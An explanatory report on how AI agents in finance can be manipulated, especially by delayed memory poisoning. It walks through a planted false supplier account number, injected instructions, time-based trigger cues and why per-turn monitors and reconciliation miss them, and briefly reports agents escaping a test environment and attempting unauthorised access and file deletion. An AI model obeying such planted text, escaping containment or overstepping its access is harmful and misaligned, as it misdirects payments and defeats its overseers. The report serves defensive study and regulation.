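# AI Agents in Finance: Delayed Manipulation, Its Costs and the Assurance Practices That Might Contain It

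## How AI agents are used in finance and how outsiders can influence them

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text to read and produce language. An LLM agent uses such a model to plan a series of steps and carry them out through other software with limited human direction. A financial agent is an LLM agent whose tools or outputs can move money, place orders, or decide on credit, insurance claims or compliance. Banks, insurers and payment firms now run or test financial agents, and since May 2026 customers of some retail brokers have been able to connect their own agents to live accounts.

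AI agents in finance act on text such as headlines, social media posts, emails, invoices and web pages, much of which is written by outsiders. An outsider who controls a little of that text may be able to change a trade or a payment without stealing a password. How serious this risk is depends largely on what the agents do today and how much their owners let them do on their own.

### How an agent works

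Computers traded long before language models existed. A fixed trading algorithm follows rules its programmers wrote in advance, usually about numbers in a known format, such as selling if the price drops 5% below the purchase price. The same numbers always produce the same order. Classical machine learning, which banks use to score payments for fraud, is less rigid because the model learns its weights from past transactions with known outcomes, but it still takes in a fixed list of fields and outputs a score. A chatbot accepts any text but returns only text, so its bad advice can cause a loss only if a person acts on it.

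An agent can take open-ended requests like a chatbot and act on them like an algorithm. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, describes a system that receives a goal, breaks it into smaller tasks, uses tools such as databases to do them, checks the results and revises its approach. The sample requests in Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, a help page from the US online broker, show the range. One is to buy $100 of a stock every time its price falls 2% or more in a day, which a fixed algorithm could also do. Another is to look through news and industry reports and build a portfolio of little-known companies in the AI supply chain, a task nobody could write down in advance as a trading rule.

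Suppose a customer has told such an agent to look over a portfolio each morning and trade where it finds reason to. One working cycle goes roughly like this:

1. The agent reads the day's inputs: prices, the account balance, headlines, perhaps some social media posts.
2. It retrieves its persistent state, which is whatever it keeps from one task to the next (conversation history, memory entries, saved procedures, position records). A note from last month that the customer wants no tobacco shares would be an example. The model itself keeps nothing between calls, so the software around it has to insert the stored material alongside the day's news.
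3. It decides. The model processes all of this text together and produces an action, say selling 40 shares.
4. It calls a tool. The model cannot reach the market directly. It writes out a structured request, and the broker's software executes it.
5. It saves what it learned: the trade, the reason for it, maybe a new note for tomorrow.

For the fourth step, brokers have settled on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside services, originally developed by the AI company Anthropic. According to Interactive Brokers' *AI-Powered Portfolio Analysis & Trading Tools*, an AI connected to that broker gets a defined set of tools, such as one for checking the status of an order, and never receives the customer's login credentials. The set of tools therefore limits what the agent can do, but how the agent uses them depends on the text it reads.

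Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, write the deciding step as a function. Each day the agent π turns a market snapshot m (prices, volume, technical indicators) and a body of text x (news, social media, company fundamentals) into an order:

π(m, x) = (a, q, tp, sl)

Here a is buy, sell or hold, q is the number of shares, and tp and sl are the prices at which to take a profit or cut a loss. Their test agent is small, 130 lines of Python around a single call to GPT-4o-mini, an inexpensive OpenAI model, and the formula has no term for memory. An agent with persistent state needs one more term on each side:

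π(m, x, s) = (a, q, tp, sl, s′)

where s is the state the agent retrieved and s′ is the state it saves for next time. Text that comes in through x on Monday can end up in s′ and help decide Thursday's order, when nobody is thinking about Monday's news any more. Delayed manipulation, in which an outsider plants something during one task that does its harm in a later one, uses exactly this path.

### What financial firms run

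Financial firms mostly use AI in the back office. Among the 352 firms in the Cambridge survey, the most common uses at pilot stage or beyond were process automation (79%), data visualisation (75%) and software engineering (75%). Customer support was at 74%, fraud detection at 57% and credit risk modelling at 54%. These percentages cover all kinds of AI, so they are only a rough guide to where firms use agents.

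The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, includes a case from a large international bank in its consultation draft *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (10 June 2026). The bank built an agent to spot new fraud patterns and write rules to detect them. The agent has contributed to three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules and helped to cut fraud losses by over 20% in the first half of the 2026 financial year, compared with the same period of 2025. The bank's fraud analysts must review and approve every rule before it takes effect.

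People also review the AI's work in other cases that the Financial Stability Board describes. At a large insurer, an AI system reads about 4,000 emailed requests for quick quotes a month and drafts a preliminary assessment of each in about 45 seconds, which underwriters then review. A regional bank uses generative AI to extract figures from small businesses' financial documents and draft credit proposals, cutting the time for each from more than a day to 15 minutes. The system extracts the figures with a little over 80% accuracy, so the bank's credit approvers have good reason to keep checking the proposals. In payments, firms use AI mainly to take on new customers, check their identities and score their behaviour for risk. The Board also mentions chatbots that can handle payments and loan requests, the customer-facing use most directly involved with money.

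Agents help trading desks with research, for example by comparing hedging strategies across several sources of market data. Firms are exploring agents that scan news, generate trading signals and prepare order instructions. The Board found "little evidence at present" of generative AI trading with full autonomy.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed firms between October 2025 and January 2026 and reported in April 2026 that 52% of financial firms were in "active adoption" of agentic AI. This is the most prominent adoption figure, but more than half of those firms were still running pilots. The 52% combines 29% that were piloting agents with 23% at the two more mature stages, "scaling" and "transforming". *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026), Cambridge Judge Business School's news item on the survey, describes the same 52% as "already experimenting",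 which seems the fairer wording. Adoption was higher among fintechs (technology-led newcomers) than among traditional institutions, at 57% against 45%.

The sample may also lean towards enthusiasts. Firms volunteered to take part and graded their own progress, 37% had fewer than 50 employees, and the Centre warns that firms already engaged with AI may have been more likely to answer. However, a survey by the chipmaker Nvidia, which the Centre cites, found that 21% of financial institutions had put agents into production, close to the 23%.

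These figures don't measure how many agents can move money on their own, because a firm counts as an adopter whether its agent files documents or sends payments. In the Board's cases, a member of staff stands between the agent's output and its effect. If those cases are typical, the share of firms that let an agent move money alone is probably far below 52%.

### What customers connect for themselves

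Some retail customers have given agents more authority than most firms appear to have done. On 27 May, Robinhood (2026) began letting customers connect an outside agent of their choice to a dedicated trading account. The agent can trade only with the money the customer deposits there, but according to the broker's help page, it can see the positions, balances and transaction history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts. It can place trades without confirmation if the customer has told it to act without asking. A companion product gives the agent a virtual credit card with a spending limit, and the customer chooses whether to approve each purchase.

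Robinhood states that it does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend or audit these agents, and that customers assume all the risk of the agents' orders. It offers customers a live activity feed, a notification for every trade and a way to disconnect the agent at any time, but these tools help most when the customer is watching.

Uptake has been quick from a low base. The Information, a technology news site, reported in July that Robinhood's 27.7 million customers had opened more than 70,000 agent accounts, and that some seemed to use them mainly for research. By 29 September, Robinhood (2026) counted over 150,000 customers with such accounts, and agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day, or about 200 times for each of those customers. Most of these uses were presumably look-ups rather than orders. Crypto Valley Journal's *Robinhood misses profit estimates after crypto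 slump* gives 28.7 million customers with funded accounts for the third quarter, so roughly one in 190 had opened an account for an agent, and fewer let the agent trade alone.

The September announcement also introduced agents inside Robinhood's own app, for people who would never set up a connection themselves. By default, the customer approves each trade, but they can switch approval off at any time. Robinhood also plans to add "Loops", standing instructions that an agent repeats around the clock, for instance to look for opportunities while the customer sleeps. At the end of October, Robinhood's product page, *Put institutional power to work*, still listed continuous and scheduled trading as coming soon.

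Interactive Brokers, a larger broker that gives active investors access to more than 170 markets, started from a stricter position. Its link to Anthropic's model Claude, announced on 1 June (Interactive Brokers, 2026), lets clients research stocks and generate trade instructions, but the client must approve every trade. In *Interactive Brokers Opens Accounts to Claude*, Chmiel (2026) identified this approval as the difference between the service and rivals testing fully autonomous agents. On 28 July, Interactive Brokers (2026) extended the connection beyond the official marketplaces of ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to a growing range of tools that support MCP. Wang and Saxena note that a third broker, Public.com, has also opened to customers' agents.

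### Where outsiders' text gets in

An outsider needs a channel that the agent reads. The main ones are these:

| Entry point | Who can put text there | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| News and social posts | Anyone with a public account, or with a convincing fake press-release site | A trading agent weighs a rumour about a product recall |
| Emails and invoices | Anyone who knows the address | An accounts agent reads a bill with new bank details |
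| Web pages | Anyone who runs the site or can post a review on it | A shopping agent compares sellers before it pays by virtual card |
| Tool outputs | Whoever supplies or can influence the data behind the tool | A trading agent queries a feed that summarises investor chatter |
| Other agents | Whoever influenced an agent earlier in the chain | A research agent passes its summary to the agent that trades |

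Attackers need the least access and knowledge to influence an agent through public posts. Wang and Saxena assume an attacker who can only post text on channels that the agent's news pipeline collects from, such as X or Reddit, and who knows nothing about the agent's instructions or model and has no access to the broker. Robinhood's sample requests direct agents to this kind of material; one is for an investment case based on "news, social sentiment, and recent quotes".

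In practice, the rows of the table overlap. One of the data services Robinhood announced for its agents, from a company called Narravance, tracks emerging narratives in social chatter about thousands of US stocks. To the customer this is a paid tool, but it still draws on whatever people post. Similarly, the emails in the insurer's quick-quote system come from its own front-line staff, but the client information in them originates elsewhere, so a channel that looks internal can still carry outsiders' words.

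Once an outsider's text reaches an agent, it can influence the agent in two ways. The first is prompt injection, in which the agent obeys an instruction contained in text it was only supposed to treat as data. For example, an invoice might include an instruction to pay a different account, and the agent might make the payment even though its user only asked for a summary. This is possible because the model receives instructions and data as one stream of text. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, classes prompt injection among the threats that arise after a firm has put a model to work, and includes versions hidden in characters a human reader would not see.

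In a false-information attack, an outsider invents ordinary-looking news or data, and the agent makes a wrong decision while following its own rules. For example, someone falsely posts that a company's chief executive is under arrest, and an agent with orders to sell on bad news sells. Wang and Saxena call this "information injection". A filter that searches for hidden commands will find nothing in such a post, because it contains no instructions and reads like a true report of an arrest.

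An agent can also save either kind of text to persistent state. For example, an agent that pays bills might store a supplier's account number from one invoice for later use. If the number were false, the agent would then send payments the user requested to the wrong account. The Financial Stability Board lists malicious additions to an agent's knowledge base, which it calls memory poisoning, among the risks particular to agents.

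Researchers measure all these attacks by the attack success rate, which is the share of test runs in which the attacker achieved the aim, as the study defines it. Wang and Saxena first record what the agent does without any attack, then add the false text, run the agent ten times, and count every run in which the action or the number of shares changes. If an agent that would normally hold a stock sees a false headline and then sells in six runs, buys in one and holds in three, the attack success rate is 70% by their definition, but 60% in a study that counts only sales. Another study might count only completed transfers to a thief's account. Percentages from different experiments therefore often cannot be compared directly.

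Some people think finance is especially exposed to manipulation because its agents keep records and later use them to make payments and trades. Others think existing financial rules can cover the risk, since banks and brokers already have to control their models, orders and suppliers. A more restrictive view is that agents should have less authority over money, so that less of it can be lost if an agent is manipulated.

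## The case that financial agents are especially exposed to delayed manipulation

Security researchers make the strongest case that finance is a special target. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, call financial markets the "sharpest" setting for attacks on agents, because trades are hard to undo, attackers profit directly and one agent's output quickly becomes another's input. The argument for agents with memory is that in finance they do the same jobs month after month, rely on records they keep themselves and read text from strangers. An attacker who gets one false entry into those records can profit later, when an ordinary request leads the agent to use it, and the loss may be permanent or go unnoticed.

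Experiments have shown that delayed manipulation can work, but most of them test agents in general. The claim that financial agents are more exposed than others depends much more on reasoning about money and markets than on these experiments.

### How a delayed attack works

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Plant, Persist, Trigger*, describe delayed manipulation with a two-stage model. They call a user's request, together with everything the agent does to answer it, an interaction. The history of interaction t, written h(t), contains the request, the stored state the agent started with, and the agent's actions and their results. When the interaction ends, the agent updates its persistent state s:

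s(t+1) = f(s(t), h(t))

Here f is whatever the software does to decide what to keep, such as summarising a conversation or adding a line to a memory file. The attacker cannot edit s directly, but any text the agent reads becomes part of h(t), and f may carry it into s(t+1).

An indicator U equals 1 if the attacker's aim is achieved during an interaction and 0 otherwise. In a delayed attack,

U(h(t)) = 0 and U(h(t+k)) = 1

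for some later interaction t+k, which can begin with an entirely ordinary request.

Suppose a company has an agent that pays its suppliers. On day 3, a user asks the agent to go through the accounts inbox. One email appears to come from a regular supplier and gives new bank details, which are false. The agent saves the account number in its notes on that supplier. No money has moved, so U = 0. On day 31, the user asks the agent to pay the supplier's invoice for $48,000. The agent looks up the saved number and sends the payment. The tool and the amount are right, but the account belongs to the attacker, so U = 1 and the company may have lost all the money. Since t counts interactions, not days, k would be about 140 if the agent handled five requests a day.

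A check on day 3 would find little wrong, because suppliers do change banks, the email contains no command, and the agent only takes a note. On day 31, a monitor of the agent's inputs and actions finds a real request from the real user, a real invoice, and an account number from the company's own records. The email is not among that day's inputs. Li and colleagues warn that defences which inspect only what the agent reads during each request may fail for this reason. The user gets no warning either, because the request that triggers the harm may have nothing to do with the one that planted it. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) write in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* that detection confined to a single turn cannot observe both the start and the end of the attack.

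A record of provenance (where a piece of information came from and what has changed it since) would link the payment to the email behind it. If the note recorded that the account number came from an unverified email, a simple rule could hold the payment until someone had phoned the supplier. But an agent can lose this information when it condenses what it has read. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment in which agents sometimes recorded a user's claim more confidently than the user had stated it. Similarly, "an email says the supplier has changed banks" could become "the supplier's account is" followed by the false number. Four weeks later, the note would look the same as one that somebody had checked.

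The false account number is a corrupted record, a stored fact that misdirects an action the user did ask for. The attacker could instead have planted an instruction, such as one to make an extra transfer the next time the agent pays an invoice. The agent would then make two payments on day 31 instead of the one the user requested, and a monitor that compared actions with requests could spot the extra payment. A corrupted record produces no extra action for such a monitor to spot. In one of Li and colleagues' simulated cases, a user asks an agent to remove a discontinued product from an online shop. The agent calls the right function but uses a product number that the attacker supplied, so it deletes the wrong product. Across the seven models they tested, corrupted records succeeded more often on average than planted instructions.

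*MemSecBench* (2026) calls this kind of error "action binding failure": the agent uses remembered content to fill in a recipient or another detail of an action without checking it sufficiently. The closest tested match to the supplier example is a shopping case in *After the Attacker Leaves* (2026). The agent reads a product page with a forged question-and-answer section claiming that the shop has changed its payment address. The agent saves this as a standing note, and on a later order the attacker's address replaces the shop's as the payee. The test scored the user's shopping task as fully completed. This attack falls between the two types because the note contains both a false fact about the shop and an instruction for filling in future orders.

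Having an agent ask the user for help does not always protect against manipulation. Li and colleagues also planted instructions that lacked a detail the attacker did not know, such as an account identifier. In successful attacks, the agent later asked the user for the detail as though the task required it, then used the answer for the attacker's purpose.

### Why finance might be worse

Researchers have only recently begun to test delayed attacks systematically. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026, sorted attacks by how long they take to act, and found no benchmark for attacks that carry over between sessions. Li and colleagues have since built one, as have Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), whose *MemoryDojo* includes banking as one of four domains.

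The broadest review specific to finance is *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge") by Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026). It covers agentic commerce, in which agents negotiate, buy and pay with little human oversight. Drawing on 142 papers, protocol documents, industry reports and other sources, it sorts threats into five areas: the integrity of the agent's decisions, authorisation of transactions, trust between agents, market manipulation and regulatory compliance. It then traces 12 routes by which a failure in one part of the system causes harm in another. For example, injected text can lead an agent to sign a transaction, and small errors in a price feed can gradually distort a portfolio. None of the 12 routes starts in the agent's memory, but Mao and colleagues separately discuss attacks on memory as a threat to integrity. Attackers may get false content saved, craft entries that the agent's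 search will prefer, or exploit outdated entries.

Companies pay suppliers, wages and rent on a schedule, so an attacker who has planted a false account number can count on a later payment to trigger the attack. Repetition also gives a failed attack another chance, so a false account number that does no harm in March may still misdirect April's payment. Li and colleagues took cases in which an agent had saved the attacker's content but the attack had then failed, and triggered the attack again in a new session. Among corrupted records saved to memory, the share that succeeded rose from 60.7% to 94.3% on the model Qwen3.5-Plus and from 27.6% to 57.1% on Qwen3.5-Flash.

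An agent can also come to treat its own mistake as a precedent. In all five memory systems that Yang and colleagues tested, agents saved the attacker's content in new entries during later tasks. If the supplier agent notes on day 31 that it paid the false account, it will have two consistent entries when the next invoice arrives. Yang and colleagues suggest that several such entries can make a malicious instruction look like an established requirement.

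Finance runs on predictable dates, so an attacker can tie a planted instruction to a payment deadline or the end of the month. Li and colleagues tested instructions that waited for a particular cue in the user's next request. With the ordinary trigger, which depended on the tool the agent used, 12% succeeded on both Qwen models. When the cue was a mention of time, such as a deadline for a weekly audit, 88% and 82% succeeded. A cue about the user feeling stressed worked nearly as well, at 86% and 76%. The advantage therefore seems to come from having a recognisable cue of any kind, and people give those to all sorts of agents, not just financial ones.

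A company may keep a supplier's details for years. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) tested whether planted content loses its effect as an agent does other work, and found no consistent decline over up to five harmless tasks. Li and colleagues tested corrupted records on Qwen3.5-Plus over up to 20 interactions. The attack's success rate fell from 62.7% to 40.7% when the false content was only in the conversation history, but only from 49.3% to 42.7% when it was in memory. Both tests are short compared with the supplier example, which has about 140 interactions.

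Other experiments suggest that a long history can protect an agent. Yang and colleagues filled agents' memories with about 50 sessions of ordinary conversation before planting anything. The attacker's content then had to compete for retrieval, and it affected fewer later tasks in all five systems and none in one of them. In the system with the highest rate, it affected 5.3% of later tasks, but 45% of the runs contained at least one affected task, and a single one could cause a serious loss if it is a large payment. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) likewise found that attacks became much harder when memory already held correct entries about the victim, even with only six at the start of the test.

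A supplier whom the company has paid correctly for years may therefore be a harder target than a new one. But the email on day 3 announces a change of bank, which gives the agent a reason to prefer the new account number to the one in its older records. Researchers have measured persistence, but they have only inferred that financial records make it worse, and the evidence on well-filled memories counts partly against that inference.

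Trading agents read news and social media that almost anyone can write. Wang and Saxena examined 15 published designs for trading agents and found none that both recorded where its information came from and required a second source before acting. They rated the designs as described in the papers, so a running system could have controls that its paper leaves out. Three designs received the worst rating for memory attacks because they store and update their own experience, while three others had no long-term memory to attack.

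An agent is more exposed when its channels share a memory. *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (2025) tested ElizaOS, a framework for agents that handle cryptocurrency, and showed that a false memory planted through the chat service Discord could affect a user on X. Finance is not unusual in these respects, however. Shopping, travel and email agents also read strangers' text, and a payments agent that sees only invoices may be less exposed than they are.

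Attackers can profit directly from manipulating financial agents. Someone who steals medical records still has to sell them, but someone who redirects a payment already has the money. In markets, Wang and Saxena note, an attacker can take a position first and profit when manipulated agents move the price. This is reasoning about motives, not a measurement of what attackers earn, but it is hard to dispute because fraudsters were sending false bank details to human clerks long before agents existed. Taking the profit does leave a trail, because someone must own the receiving account or the trading position.

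One argument that financial agents are especially exposed is that their payments are hard to reverse. Wang and Saxena argue that an executed order settles before any person reviews it. Mao and colleagues also treat irreversibility as central, but they concentrate on payments through blockchains and software interfaces and exclude traditional payment systems, where they note that reversibility is different. The argument is therefore strongest for cryptocurrency, and for cards and bank transfers it depends on the rules of the payment system. Recovery depends on how quickly someone notices after the money has gone, so the four weeks between planting and payment make no difference to it.

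Good traders lose money on many days, so a loss does not show that someone has tampered with a trading agent's memory. Wang and Saxena argue that this market noise delays detection, and *TradeTrap* (2025) offers the closest measured support. It altered the files in which trading agents keep their positions. The agents did not collapse or take extreme risks, but they performed persistently worse. For one agent, the largest fall from a peak in the portfolio's value grew from 2.33% to 3.41%, even though its returns were less volatile. The researchers could see the damage because they had an untampered agent for comparison, which an owner normally lacks. But they changed the files directly, which an outsider who can only send text could not do, and it is an inference that owners would have missed the losses. Market noise also would not hide a missing $48,000 payment, because the supplier would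 ask for it.

The best-measured effects, repetition and persistence, apply to any agent with a memory. The features most particular to finance mostly affect how much an attacker gains and how much the victim can recover, which an attack success rate does not measure. In one of MemoryDojo's banking tests, an attack counts as successful if the agent sends $10 to the attacker's account, whether or not anyone would notice or could get the money back.

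### What ledgers and reconciliation would catch

The main objection to this position is that finance also has unusually good records. If an agent has a false memory of how many shares a user owns, it will conflict with the broker's records, whereas there may be nothing to contradict a false memory of the user's favourite hotel. Firms routinely reconcile their records, which means comparing two sets that ought to agree, such as a company's ledger and its bank statement. Mao and colleagues similarly recommend periodic audits that compare agents' stored memories with independently verifiable blockchain records.

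Reconciliation only helps if there is an independent record of the fact in question, and it only prevents a loss if the comparison comes before the agent acts. Working through some likely corruptions gives a mixed picture:

| False content in the agent's memory | Independent record | Would reconciliation catch it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The number of shares held | The broker's account | Yes, but trades made before the comparison stand |
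| A paid invoice marked as unpaid | Bank statement | Yes, though perhaps only after a second payment |
| An instruction to make an extra transfer | Bank statement and approved invoices | Yes, after the payment, because no invoice matches it |
| A supplier's account number | Bank details the company has verified with the supplier | Only if the comparison includes account numbers |
| The same number, copied by the agent into the supplier file | The supplier's own list of unpaid invoices | Usually not until the supplier complains |
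| A false report about a company's prospects | None in the ledger | No |

The supplier example would pass a basic reconciliation, because the ledger and the bank statement both show $48,000 paid on day 31 against the same invoice number. The company would probably learn of the problem when the supplier asked about the missing payment, perhaps weeks later.

A better check is to compare the account number with a verified supplier file before the money is sent. It would be better still to require the agent to take account numbers only from that file, never from its own notes. Either measure would stop the attack on day 31 even if nobody detected the false email on day 3. This is a serious objection to the claim that finance is especially exposed, because many companies already keep such a file. Both measures fail if the agent is allowed to update the file itself, because it could enter the false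 number there too.

Finding the error does not necessarily remove it from the agent. *MemSecBench* lists failures in which someone corrects or deletes a memory but the old content stays in effect. In a related experiment by Lin and colleagues, removing harmful procedures that an agent had learned from experience recovered little of the lost performance, because the agent had already built other procedures from them. If the company corrects its ledger but not the agent's notes, the agent could still have the false account number when the next invoice arrives.

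An agent's records of its positions are much easier to protect than its beliefs about the market, because positions can be checked against a ledger. An agent that fetched its holdings from the broker before each trade would have had little need for the files altered in *TradeTrap*. But suppose an agent saves an invented report that a company is under investigation, and sells the company's shares two weeks later. The broker's statement will match the agent's own trading record, because the sale really took place. To find the error, someone would have to check the reason for the sale against other sources.

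The case for special exposure is therefore weakest for a firm that pays from a verified supplier file, and stronger for agents that maintain their own lists of payees or trade on news stored in their memory. Many retail customers who connect agents to brokerage accounts are probably in the more exposed group. They get accurate statements from the broker, but usually have nobody whose job is to ask why the agent made a trade.

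## The case that existing financial regulation can cover AI agents

Regulators and trade bodies who think existing rules can cover AI agents start from the principle that a bank is responsible for its payments, whether a clerk, a spreadsheet or an outside contractor prepares them. The law places duties on the firm and its senior managers, so replacing the clerk with an agent does not change those duties. Rules that require a result, such as avoiding harm to customers, also do not need rewriting when the technology changes, while a law written for the agents of 2026 could be out of date before it took effect.

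The UK has taken this position most explicitly. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms treat their customers and behave in markets, does not plan extra regulations for AI. It relies on existing frameworks, which in its view "mitigate many of the risks associated with AI". *Response to call for views* (2025), by the banks' trade body UK Finance, had urged regulators to work out with the industry how existing frameworks apply to agents rather than introduce new rules or guidance. The FCA has nevertheless published guidance.

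### Duties that follow the firm

Several UK regimes already apply to AI, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes senior managers personally accountable for defined parts of a firm's business. Banking supervisors expect banks to manage model risk by keeping an inventory of the models they rely on and validating, monitoring and challenging them. Rules on outsourcing cover models bought from technology companies, and rules on operational resilience cover failures of important services. In December 2025, the FCA's chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, told Reuters that the regulator would apply the senior managers regime to agents, along with the Consumer Duty, its main rule on the treatment of retail customers (The Star, *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator*, 2025).

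Suppose a UK bank lets an agent handle customers' payments. In March, an attacker's email plants a false account number in the agent's memory, and in April the agent sends a customer's rent to the attacker. The bank's duties still apply even if another company built the model and none of the bank's staff saw the email. The manager in charge of payments may have to show what steps the bank took to prevent such an error. The regulator can ask for this even if the law doesn't define an agent, a memory or a prompt injection.

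The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), made up of the FCA and three other UK regulators, anticipated such cases in *The future of agentic AI*. According to Digital Watch's summary of the paper, also titled *The future of agentic AI*, no UK regulator will accept "my agent did it" as a defence. The summary also warns that liability is much harder to attribute than with conventional software, because different companies may supply the model, build the system around it and put it to use. The bank in the example could therefore owe its customer the rent and be unable to establish which supplier, if any, should reimburse it.

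A bank that is responsible for the loss has a strong reason to prevent it, but may not know how. A bank that has never heard of delayed manipulation might think a filter for hidden commands is enough. How well existing regulation prevents such losses therefore depends heavily on whether regulators explain what a general duty requires of a firm whose agent has a memory.

### From the Mills Review to the FCA's guidance

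In January 2026 the FCA launched the Mills Review into the long-term effects of AI on retail financial services. According to JD Supra's *FCA Studying Impact of AI On Financial Services*, the FCA asked, among other things, whether two of its main sets of rules, the Consumer Duty and the senior managers regime, "remain fit for purpose". The review excluded wholesale markets except where their effects might spill over to retail customers, so it has little relevance to a bank's own trading agents.

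The law firm Lewis Silkin, in *FCA publishes outcome of Mills Review on AI-driven change* (2026), summarises the key message of the Mills Review, published in July, as a shift in AI from a back-office tool to a more autonomous layer in the delivery of regulated services. Another law firm, Freshfields (2026), reports that the review found mostly limited autonomy so far, with people still operating the AI or collaborating with it. As that changes, according to the review, the right degree of autonomy is likely to depend on the risk of the activity, how easily a decision can be reversed and how strong the firm's governance is. Firms might automate routine, reversible tasks and keep stronger human controls over high-value actions.

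This tiered approach fits existing regulation well, but a delayed attack can make a risky action look routine. A firm that classifies actions by task would put paying a regular supplier's monthly invoice in the automated tier. But that payment is far riskier if the account number has changed since the last one, so the firm would have to consider what is new about a payment, as well as its type and size, when assigning a tier.

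In October, the FCA published its first examples of good and poor practice from firms' AI testing. Rusu stressed that firms should know who is accountable before they deploy a system, and should test it under stress and plan for its failure, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). The FCA also confirmed that its major-incident reporting rules will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses. This could be especially useful against delayed manipulation, though only when a bank detects it. A bank that finds a false account number in an agent's memory before any payment is made has lost nothing and has little reason to tell its competitors, whose agents may have the same number in memory.

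The FCA's guidance on agents, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), followed on 24 November. It is addressed to technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026) reports that the FCA is mainly concerned about agents that go beyond providing information and start to move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed and scale. The regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance, whether the firm built the system or bought it. The Consumer Duty also applies, and requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm.

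According to Infosecurity Magazine, senior managers must take "reasonable steps" to understand the risks of the AI in their area and make sure that oversight and escalation match those risks. A firm must show that it understands how much autonomy its systems have and which controls they need "in real time and in stress situations". The FCA can fine firms that break its rules, censure them publicly, ban individuals from regulated work and prosecute.

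Now that several experiments on delayed attacks have been published, a bank would find it hard to argue that harm from a poisoned memory was unforeseeable. A strength of general duties is that they become more demanding as knowledge improves, without anyone having to amend them. Their weakness is that firms may learn what counts as a reasonable step only when the FCA takes action against someone. A bank could know exactly which tools its agent can use and how much it can spend, yet not know what the agent has stored about each payee.

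### The Financial Stability Board's sound practices

The Financial Stability Board gives more detailed advice on agents. Its June draft offered firms a "menu" of 12 sound practices. The Board, which cannot bind anyone, said the practices are not an international standard and do not replace local law, but it "strongly encouraged" boards and senior managers to refer to them. The final report, published on 15 October after a consultation, has the same status.

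Four of the practices concern the whole organisation. Under the first two, boards should align AI with the firm's strategy and risk appetite, and define who is accountable for it. Under the other two, the firm should bring AI into its existing risk management, with proper records of where it uses AI, and keep its skills and governance up to date. The remaining eight, as set out in DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), follow an AI system from selection to use and cover risk assessment, choice of technology, data governance, explainability, performance, human oversight, cyber security and outside suppliers.

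Most of this would apply equally to a credit-scoring model from ten years ago. The advice specific to agents is mainly in the practices on human oversight and cyber security, where the draft listed concrete controls. The table applies some of them to the supplier attack described earlier, in which an agent saves a false account number on day 3 and pays $48,000 to it on day 31.

| Control in the June draft | What it would do against the supplier attack |
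| --- | --- |
| Human approval, or approval by two people, above a certain value | Stops the payment only if someone checks the account number as well as the amount |
| No direct access to payment systems, so that a person must execute each payment | The same, with more chances to notice |
| The fewest permissions the agent needs for its task | Prevents the agent from changing a verified supplier file, but not from paying |
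| Records of the data and tools the agent used at each step | Help to trace the payment to the email afterwards, if the records go back to day 3 |
| Controls on data provenance | Could hold the payment, if the stored number is still labelled as coming from an unverified email |
| Adversarial testing before and after launch | Could expose the weakness, if testers plant content in one session and check for harm in later ones |

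All six controls could help, and none requires a new law. But a firm could adopt every one in good faith and still lose the $48,000, because each depends on a detail that the draft left the firm to decide.

The draft also described real-time human monitoring as impractical once a firm uses many agents, and called it a misconception that human involvement ensures effective oversight. It advised firms to investigate reviewers who approve everything an agent recommends. But even a careful reviewer might approve the supplier payment, because everything except the account number is genuine.

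The final report strengthened the advice on agents. The Board cited feedback on the draft, growing interest in agents among financial firms and the distinct risks they pose, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. Reuters also set the change against a series of incidents that had worried policymakers, including one in July in which an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The Board now calls more intensive human oversight critical in higher-risk uses. It also asks firms to set clear, risk-based approval triggers, conditions under which an agent must stop and ask a person, such as an amount or a new payee. These triggers partly address the draft's concern about monitoring, since people need to look only at the actions that meet a condition. For the supplier attack, the choice of condition matters more than the number of approvals,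 because a trigger for changed bank details would direct the reviewer to the one thing that is wrong.

DIGIT describes a test, which appears in the final report, in which a large life insurer found that its agents could be manipulated into trying to access systems without permission. One agent tried to delete data files. The test supports the Board's advice on adversarial testing because the insurer found the problem before it caused any reported harm.

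The Board also dropped the draft's suggestion that firms with growing numbers of agents adapt their human resources controls and treat agents as "synthetic employees". The idea had some practical appeal, because firms already know how to give staff an identity, limited permissions and a supervisor. In the final report, the Board instead tells firms to recognise that "AI agents do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. It adds that an agent's actions and capabilities can change over time, especially with new tools or prompts, as quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026).

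The comparison with employees is particularly weak on memory. A clerk will probably remember that a supplier's new account number came from an email, whereas an agent may have kept only the number. Supporters of existing rules can accept this and keep their position, since a bank is also responsible for its spreadsheets, which do not reason at all. But they can't simply assume that controls designed for staff will work on agents.

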